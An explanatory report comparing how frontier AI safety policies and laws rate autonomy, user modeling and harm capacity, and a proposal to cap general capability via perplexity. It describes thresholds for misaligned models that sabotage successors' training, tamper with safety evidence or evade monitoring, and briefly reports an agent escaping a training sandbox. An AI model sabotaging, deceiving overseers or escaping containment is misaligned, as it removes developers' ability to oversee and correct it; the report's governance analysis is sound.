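# Should frontier safety policies rate autonomy, user modeling and harm capacity separately?

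## What frontier safety policies are and what they could rate

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable AI models and for adding safeguards as those models grow more dangerous. "Frontier" models are those that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

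The policies began as voluntary promises and are still partly voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with such a framework. Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to adopting one.

Most frontier safety policies cover a narrow range of dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which the big developers belong, describes their approach in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A danger belongs in a policy if the model adds to it beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. To illustrate the scale, the Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, where "catastrophic" means more than 1,000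 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Less serious failures, such as a chatbot getting a tax question wrong, usually fall under a company's other rules.

### How a policy works, step by step

Developers start by describing a threat. Analysts may begin with a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen or a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask what a model could contribute to it, or they may begin with what models can do and ask where that might lead. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Both approaches should produce a fairly specific scenario that describes who the attacker is, which tasks they would have to complete, and which of those tasks the model would make easier.

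The developer uses the scenario to define a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for example, has four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is at "medium" if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat. It is at "high" if it gives meaningful help to such an expert working on a new threat, or to someone with an ordinary science education working on a known one. One way to reach "critical" is to make it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. These definitions combine how skilled the person is with how harmful the weapon is, and they include the model's own ability only as uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than with other available tools.

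Developers must measure uplift against a baseline, and they disagree about which one to use. A baseline fixed at a past date gives a steady standard but may leave a careful company behind its less careful rivals. The alternative is to compare each new model with whatever is available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which successive models may each add too little danger to cross a threshold but together add a lot.

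The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a compromise. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, but testers can check what a model is able to do, and its capabilities are a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used to train it.

Evaluators then test the model by asking it questions, setting it tasks, and trying to get dangerous material out of it. They may also run an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model to people who have, say, only an internet connection. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test could pass a model that is over the threshold. Seven of the twelve policies that METR surveyed include an intention to test this thoroughly, and nine specify when or how often to test.

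If the model reaches the threshold, the policy requires safeguards, which are any measures that lower risk. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Others govern its use by blocking dangerous answers, monitoring what users do, or limiting what the model has permission to access. The rule that links a rating to a required safeguard is called the trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical policy as a set of "if-then commitments".

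After adding the safeguards, the developer still has to judge whether the model is safe enough to release or train further. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the EU's version of the procedure, a developer that finds the remaining risk unacceptable adds mitigations and then assesses the risks again from the start. The last resort is to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), an earlier edition of the same survey, reproduces the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. Eight of the twelve policies of 2025 include conditions for halting development.

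Most policies organize their thresholds by harm domain, meaning a kind of danger that the policy tracks. METR found that the most common domains are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some policies add others, such as large-scale persuasion or a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running. NVIDIA's risk categories instead depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, which is closer to rating a system by its properties. The three properties at issue in this report are autonomy, user modeling and harm capacity.

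### Autonomy, user modeling and harm capacity

Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a task without human involvement. For example, an assistant asked to help with a weekend trip might send back a list of trains and wait. An assistant with more autonomy would pick a train, book a hotel, pay for both, and rebook if the train is canceled.

But the owner of the second assistant could also tell it to ask before every payment. It would still be able to manage alone, but it would no longer be allowed to. Granted autonomy is how far a system is allowed to act without human involvement in a given use, regardless of what it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its whole scheme on this idea. It holds an agent's abilities and surroundings fixed and lets the developer choose a role for the user, from "operator", who makes the decisions, through collaborator,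 consultant and approver, to "observer". A system can also have a lot of granted autonomy and be able to do very little with it. The paper's example is a program that runs unsupervised in the background all day and whose only tool is a calculator.

The literature uses "autonomy" for both a system's ability to act on its own and the human oversight it operates under. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control, which sounds like an ability, but several of its proposed levels also depend on how much oversight a person keeps. A report that a system has "level 4 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which meaning it uses.

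User modeling means forming and using a picture of what a particular person knows, believes and feels, and where they are vulnerable. A math tutor does this when they notice that a pupil adds fractions by adding the denominators as well as the numerators, then choose the next exercise to expose the mistake.

User modeling is different from persuasion, which is changing what a person believes or does, and from manipulation, which is persuasion by deceptive or exploitative means. A tutor can model a pupil closely without manipulating them, and a mass-produced leaflet can persuade people its printer knows nothing about. The worrying cases combine user modeling with persuasion, as when a swindler learns that someone has just been widowed and shapes the pitch around it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has entries for persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy (flattering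 or validating the user), but none for user modeling. The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* comes nearer by listing "personalised targeting", but only as a means of harmful manipulation, which leaves out modeling like the tutor's.

Harm capacity is the scale of damage a system could do, or help a person do, given the tools and access it has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. The two may have identical financial knowledge. They call the underlying property "efficacy" and score it from 0 to 5 by combining how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with slight powers over physical objects scores 3, and so does one with moderate powers that acts only through people. Efficacy differs slightly from harm capacity because it counts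 good effects as well as bad ones. Most importantly here, though, both depend partly on things outside the model.

### Capability, propensity and access

A rating can describe what a system can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), or what tools and permissions it has (its access). For example, an assistant that handles email may be capable of writing a message that would trick an employee into giving up a password, but have a propensity to refuse nearly every request to write one. Its access is limited if it has permission to draft messages but not to send them.

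The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* includes all three among its sources of risk, with "affordances" as the name for tools, permissions and other circumstances of use. Autonomy appears there twice, first as the capability "to operate autonomously" and then, under affordances, as the "level of human oversight". Manipulation also appears twice, as something a model can do and as something it may tend to do. The double entries are sensible, because each of the three properties in question can be read in all three ways:

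| Property | As a capability | As a propensity | As access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can finish a day's work unaided | Tends to press on without asking | Has permission to act without approval |
| User modeling | Can infer a person's worries from a few messages | Tends to play on those worries | Has a store of the person's past conversations |
| Harm capacity | Can write working attack code | Tends to write it on request | Can run it on a live network |

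A developer can rate a model's capability once, before release, because it is largely in place by the time training ends, though better software around the model can still raise what it achieves. Access changes whenever a customer connects a new tool, so the profile of one underlying model may "vary hugely", as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it, with the environment and the tools around it. A rating of access therefore belongs to each product built on the model, and there may be thousands of those, most of which the developer will never see.

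Different safeguards also affect different columns. Training a model to refuse changes its propensity, and removing a permission changes its access, but neither changes the underlying capability much. A thief who stole the weights would get that capability, could supply any tools, and could try to train the refusals away. That is a reason to base protection against theft on capability alone. Capability alone is a much less obvious basis for deciding how closely a person must supervise a model with access to a company's bank account.

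If a policy required tighter permissions whenever a system's granted autonomy was high, tightening them would lower the autonomy rating and, read literally, end the requirement. The requirement therefore has to depend on the access a developer proposes to give, before any safeguard reduces it. The European code avoids this problem for the required part of the rating, because developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities. The problem could still arise with the propensities or other measures they may add.

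### Three ways of rating, and the question

A policy with one general scale assigns each model a level for its overall ability and requires stronger safeguards of every kind at higher levels. The amount of computing used in training is a rough stand-in for such a scale.

A policy with one threshold per kind of harm has separate thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack and other harms. A model can cross some thresholds and not others, and its safeguards depend on which ones it has crossed.

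Rating each property separately produces a rating profile, a set of scores for one system that are not combined into a single number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up such profiles for four systems, including a driverless Waymo car and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They scored autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, but not user modeling.

The question is which ratings should trigger which safeguards, and whether the ratings should be kept separate. They could be separate in two ways. A developer could publish separate scores for autonomy and harm capacity but require both to be high before a safeguard applies, such as human approval of every action. Or each score could trigger its own safeguards, so that strong user modeling led to limits on stored personal data even in a system that could do little other damage. Someone might well accept separate scores but reject separate triggers.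 The case for separate triggers also needs at least one realistic system that would get different safeguards under them than under thresholds by kind of harm.

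## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate their models

In 2023, frontier developers partly relied on a single danger rating for each model, adding safeguards when the rating went up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have mostly moved away from this and now set separate thresholds for separate dangers. But several of those thresholds still require a combination of properties. For example, a model might reach one only if it is skilled, autonomous and good at hiding what it does. A rating profile would rate each of these properties separately.

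### One label per model in 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The chatbots of that year were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have the right safeguards ready before its models reached the next level.

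Each model therefore had one label, which determined its safeguards. Because the definition of ASL-3 joined two triggers with "or", Anthropic required the same safeguards whichever trigger a model met. A model that could run for days without help but knew nothing about pathogens would have needed the same protections as a model with the opposite strengths, even where some of them did little about its particular danger.

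In December 2023, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described the framework's scoring system as a matrix. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, before and after safeguards. The categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Autonomy therefore had its own score, as did persuasion, the closest category to user modeling in any of the early policies.

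OpenAI then used a model's highest score in any of the four categories as its overall score, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below.

Four categories with four levels each allow 256 different profiles. A model is "medium" overall if none of its scores is above medium and at least one is medium, which is true of 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of them. Two real models show what the label left out. These are the scores in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, for GPT-4o (August 2024) and o1 (December 2024):

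| Category | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| Overall | Medium | Medium |

GPT-4o only just reached medium, and only for persuasion. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, and the model was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons but not overall. o1 could also help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Both models received the same overall score, although the reasons for concern were very different.

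Merging the four scores into one, however, did not change which models OpenAI could release. The highest of four scores is medium or below exactly when all four are, so the rule was equivalent to applying the same limit to each score separately. An average would have been much worse, since three low scores could have hidden a critical one. But nobody could tell from the overall score which safeguards a model needed, and the rule treated "high" persuasion as just as strong a reason to hold a model back as "high" ability with weapons.

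### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic phased out its scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for models, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the steps. In October 2024, the company redefined "ASL" to refer to a set of safeguards instead of a model. It introduced separate capability thresholds so that it could apply safeguards based on a specific ability rather than a model's general class.

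In the same revision, Anthropic stopped using autonomy as a trigger for mandatory safeguards. The 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, get resources and keep running without people. Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not have to apply them. Anthropic had concluded that this level of autonomy did not require ASL-3 protections. It also added a new threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

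In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two, separating the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job from the ability to dramatically accelerate the whole field. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level one level in advance. It explained that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is a fairly clear rejection of its original scheme.

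Anthropic then completely rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. It also no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need, because Anthropic found that approach too rigid. At most thresholds, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a specified disaster will not happen. The term "ASL" now refers mainly to the protections already in place. Four smaller revisions followed, and the latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026.

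Version 3.4 has four thresholds, two of them about weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, which is about new weapons, if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and release something at least as bad as COVID-19. Both thresholds measure harm capacity through uplift, and neither depends on whether the model can act alone.

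A third threshold covers automated research in fields where sudden progress could upset international security. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, where either of two developments would meet the threshold. One is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is that AI progress doubles in speed, and the automation of research plausibly contributes a lot to the speedup. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

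The remaining threshold is for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where "misaligned" means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This one matters most for the question of separate ratings, because it joins four conditions:

- People rely heavily on the system.
- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously.
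- It has at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge.

Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this currently applies mostly to AI systems used inside AI companies. These systems might tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about their own safety.

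Two of the four conditions, reliance and access, describe how people use a system, while autonomy and subterfuge are abilities. Anthropic acknowledges this mixture in the column heading, "Capability or usage threshold". A model that already has both abilities may therefore cross the threshold with no change to its weights, if engineers give it access to the training pipeline and come to depend on it. In 2023, autonomy could have triggered ASL-3 without any weapons knowledge, but it now counts only in combination with the other three conditions.

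No threshold in Anthropic's policy covers persuasion or user modeling. The closest provision concerns safeguards: evidence that a model lacks "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users" can support the argument that it is safe. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack either. Anthropic covers that in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. Anthropic describes the framework as having tiers for cyber offense, for CBRN threats, and for sabotage and loss of control, and does not list one for manipulation.

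### How Anthropic applies them

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, rates each risk separately and gives no overall score. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons but not, "with some uncertainty", the one for new weapons. It rated the risks from automated research and misalignment as low. The misalignment rating had risen from "very low" after disclosures of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

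The safeguards largely followed these separate judgments. Fable, the version for the general public, has extra blocks on dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get Mythos with fewer of these blocks. These differences in blocks and access are unrelated to how autonomous the model is.

Anthropic's reports still use the word "autonomy", but in the names of specific threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as "Autonomy threat model 1" and automated research as "Autonomy threat model 2". These headings cover sabotage and the pace of research, though a reader might mistake them for Anthropic's autonomy rating. A model might work unaided for a week on a company's accounts without coming close to posing either threat.

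Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out the research threshold it used at the time. On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its sale of shares, the company announced that it had met its current research threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it rated that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

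Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but objects to its verdict on automated research. METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Whoever is right, the doubling test measures a whole laboratory, including its staff, its computers and all the models it uses, so it would be hard to say whose autonomy score should reflect the result.

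### OpenAI's categories and tiers

OpenAI replaced its beta framework in April 2025. It now tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "high" and a "critical" threshold. A model at "high" needs safeguards before release, and one at "critical" needs them during development as well. The new framework dropped the low and medium grades and the overall score.

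OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also changed the two categories closest to this report's subject, autonomy and persuasion. It put "long-range autonomy" and autonomous replication among the company's research categories, which cover dangers that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it through rules for model behavior, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. In the same revision, OpenAI moved toward separate thresholds but away from rating autonomy and persuasion separately.

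Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a second document for legal purposes. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists four risks: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Three of them have three tiers each, roughly as follows.

| Tier | Cyber offense | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
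| 1 | Gives help no better than public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes multi-step tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert; reliably evades many kinds of detection |
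| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention | Beats top experts at most complex projects; works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion |

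The words "without human intervention" appear in the top tier for both cyber and CBRN. In cyber, both routes to tier 3 require the model to act largely alone. Under a literal reading, a model that helped a skilled hacker break into every hardened system in a country, but needed the hacker's judgment at one stage of each attack, would stay at tier 2. OpenAI might well decide otherwise, since it also allows for "holistic judgment". In CBRN, autonomy is only one of two routes to tier 3. A model can also reach it with a human expert doing much of the work, provided the weapon is new and dangerous enough.

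Autonomy can raise a model's CBRN tier. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen is at tier 2. If the law regulates that pathogen and the model could make it using laboratory equipment without human help, the model would be at tier 3, though the pathogen and the number of people it could kill might be the same. Raising the rating by one tier in this example is reasonable, since a model that needs no accomplice removes one of the obstacles to an attack. But tier 3 therefore does not measure harm capacity alone, and someone who sees only the tier cannot tell whether autonomy or harm capacity put the model there.

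The loss-of-control tiers are harder to interpret because the scale works only if several properties rise together. OpenAI describes the tiers as covering autonomy, the ability to deceive and the potential for unauthorized action, and each tier also sets a standard of general skill. A model might outperform leading experts on month-long projects even though simple monitoring always catches its attempts at concealment. Its skill and autonomy would belong in tier 3 but its stealth in tier 1, and OpenAI gives no rule for such a case. A cautious evaluator would probably go by the highest-rated property, as the beta framework did across categories, while a literal one would put the model lower because tier 3 also requires stealth. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

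OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a heading but defines no tiers under it. The company says it is at an early stage in working out how to assess this risk, and it estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks. It also believes that monitoring after release is a better defense against things like influence operations than testing before release. So a model's ability to influence people has no rating in either of OpenAI's current documents, although it was the reason for GPT-4o's "medium" rating in 2024.

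### Google's autonomy threshold and what replaced it

Google once came closer than the others to giving autonomy a threshold of its own. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. Few published policies have separated acting alone from helping a person within one kind of harm as clearly as this version did for cyberattacks, with one threshold for automating simple attacks on poorly defended organizations and another for helping an amateur carry out severe ones.

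Google had dropped its separate autonomy domain by version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. It more or less replaced the domain with levels of "instrumental reasoning", meant to identify models that could deceive their overseers. Anthropic had demoted its autonomy threshold in October 2024, and OpenAI did the same in April 2025, so all three companies made these changes within about six months.

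Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". Google defines each one by working backward from a severe harm to the minimum capabilities a model would need. The framework now also has "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. "Agency" appears once, in a list of abilities that evaluators should consider across all the risks, along with tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. Cyberattack again has a single threshold, for uplift.

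Google introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. This is the current threshold closest to user modeling, because it concerns influence on people in conversation rather than mass-produced text. But it does not require the model to form a picture of the individual, so a model that swayed millions of people with the same speech could reach it. Understanding a user's fears would not be enough if the model never acted on that understanding. Like OpenAI, Google describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

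Version 3.1 also merges misalignment with machine learning research in one domain. The lowest level in this domain is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances, such as who is watching and which tools it has. A model reaches this level if it has enough of both that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The two higher levels are critical levels for research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level if it can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Google recommends a different degree of protection against theft for each critical level.

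Google and Anthropic worry about much the same risk, that a capable system will quietly work against its overseers, but they assess it differently. Anthropic includes access in the threshold. Google bases the threshold on ability and considers access afterward, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a particular deployment is acceptable. It focuses especially on "high-risk internal deployments", such as using the model to build security systems. It may also accept the risk if a model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A new tool or permission therefore does not change the model's rating, though it may change how Google responds. This approach seems cleaner, and it avoids the circularity of a rating that falls as soon as a developer acts on it. However, outsiders learn less from the rating alone about how dangerous the system is in use.

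### The European code and California's law

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice always requires developers to identify the same four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. The Code places the capabilities, propensities and affordances that can contribute to any of these risks on a level below them.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who want to follow the code, restates both levels. It lists persuasion and autonomy as separate capabilities, alongside deception, self-replication, offensive cyber skill and others. The code's checklist therefore already has most of what a separate rating would need, but the code doesn't score the entries. METR's template assigns tiers, and the safeguards that go with them, to the four risks.

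The template gives each of those risks at least one tier beyond what the developer's current models can do. OpenAI offers its Frontier Governance Framework as a summary of how it meets the code, but has no tier for manipulation. In METR's version, harmful manipulation in the code means using persuasion, deception or individually tailored messages to distort what people do or believe, where the targets are either very large groups or people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition covers a chatbot that exploits a finance minister or a million retirees, but not one that exploits a single retiree, however closely it models him.

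California's Senate Bill 53 is narrower, and it makes human oversight part of the definition of harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

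Autonomy therefore matters for only some harms under California's law. The law covers a terrorist's use of a model to make nerve gas, even if he supervises every step. It apparently does not cover a billion-dollar cyberattack if a criminal directs the model through every step, because a human is overseeing it. This condition also concerns the autonomy a model is granted, not its ability to act alone, since it depends on whether anyone was in fact supervising. Manipulation is not a separate category, and the law could cover it only through crimes such as extortion or theft by false pretense, which usually involve manipulating a victim.

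### Where each property appears

None of these documents rates user modeling as such, so the middle column of the table gives the nearest equivalent.

| Document | Autonomy | User modeling | Harm capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | One of four conditions for misaligned AI; implicit in automated research | No threshold; lack of a propensity to manipulate users counts as evidence of safety | Two weapons thresholds; sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
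| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Part of sabotage and loss of control | Not among the listed risks | Tiers for cyber offense and CBRN |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Research category with no threshold | Persuasion handled elsewhere | "High" and "critical" thresholds for weapons and cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | In the top cyber and CBRN tiers; combined with skill and deception in loss of control | Harmful manipulation named, but without tiers | Three tiers each for cyber and CBRN |
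| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Agency" as a general factor; implicit in automated research | One exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | Uplift thresholds for cyber and CBRN |
| EU Code of Practice | A capability, and also an affordance in the form of human oversight | Persuasion as a capability; personalized targeting as a means of manipulation | Cyber offense and CBRN among the four named risks |
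| California, Senate Bill 53 | Absence of human oversight is a condition for cyberattack and other crimes | Only through crimes such as extortion and fraud | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

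## The case for one scale of general capability

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped giving its models an overall score, but on November 30, 2026, it proposed a new one for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a limit and not go past it until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to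 a company that did not.

Most thresholds in today's policies concern a particular skill, such as helping to make a pathogen or breaking into a network. Altman and Brockman worry about the gap in overall ability between AI and people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Even if a developer blocked every use of such a system for weapons and hacking, it might still do work that nobody could check. If that is the danger, policies should limit general ability, and companies need a way to measure it. OpenAI suggests perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ".

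### What perplexity measures

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results, which teaches it to work through hard problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining.

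Suppose a model is tested on a text that wasn't in its training data, and it gives the four tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and its fourth root, 1/4, is the model's typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

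Predicting text well can take a lot of understanding. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, for example, a model has to add up the lines above it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Prompting and reinforcement learning then bring out what the predictor can do.

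Pachocki supports this with the history of OpenAI's models, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing before it answered. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to one at about 0.76, which then answered long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

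### Training compute, the older version

Governments had already tried a cruder general scale, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and its developer can calculate this before training starts.

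Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

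Both rules used compute to pick out the developers that needed closer attention, and relied on testing to find the dangers. Neither stopped anyone from training a bigger model. The American order also set a much lower compute threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so even its drafters did not trust one number for every kind of model.

Compute has become a worse guide to capability as algorithms have become more efficient. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold in their laws on frontier developers. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's response to OpenAI, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,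 took less than 10²⁶ operations. Perplexity avoids this problem because it measures the result of training rather than the compute used.

### The advantages of one number

Perplexity is easy to measure. An evaluator runs the model over a fixed body of text and averages its prediction error, while an uplift study needs human volunteers and sometimes a laboratory. Perplexity also stays useful much longer than ordinary benchmarks, which stop distinguishing between models once the models get nearly every question right.

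Companies could also use a single scale to compare their models, which matters if they want to agree on a shared limit. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company would be more willing to stop if it could verify that its rivals had stopped at the same point.

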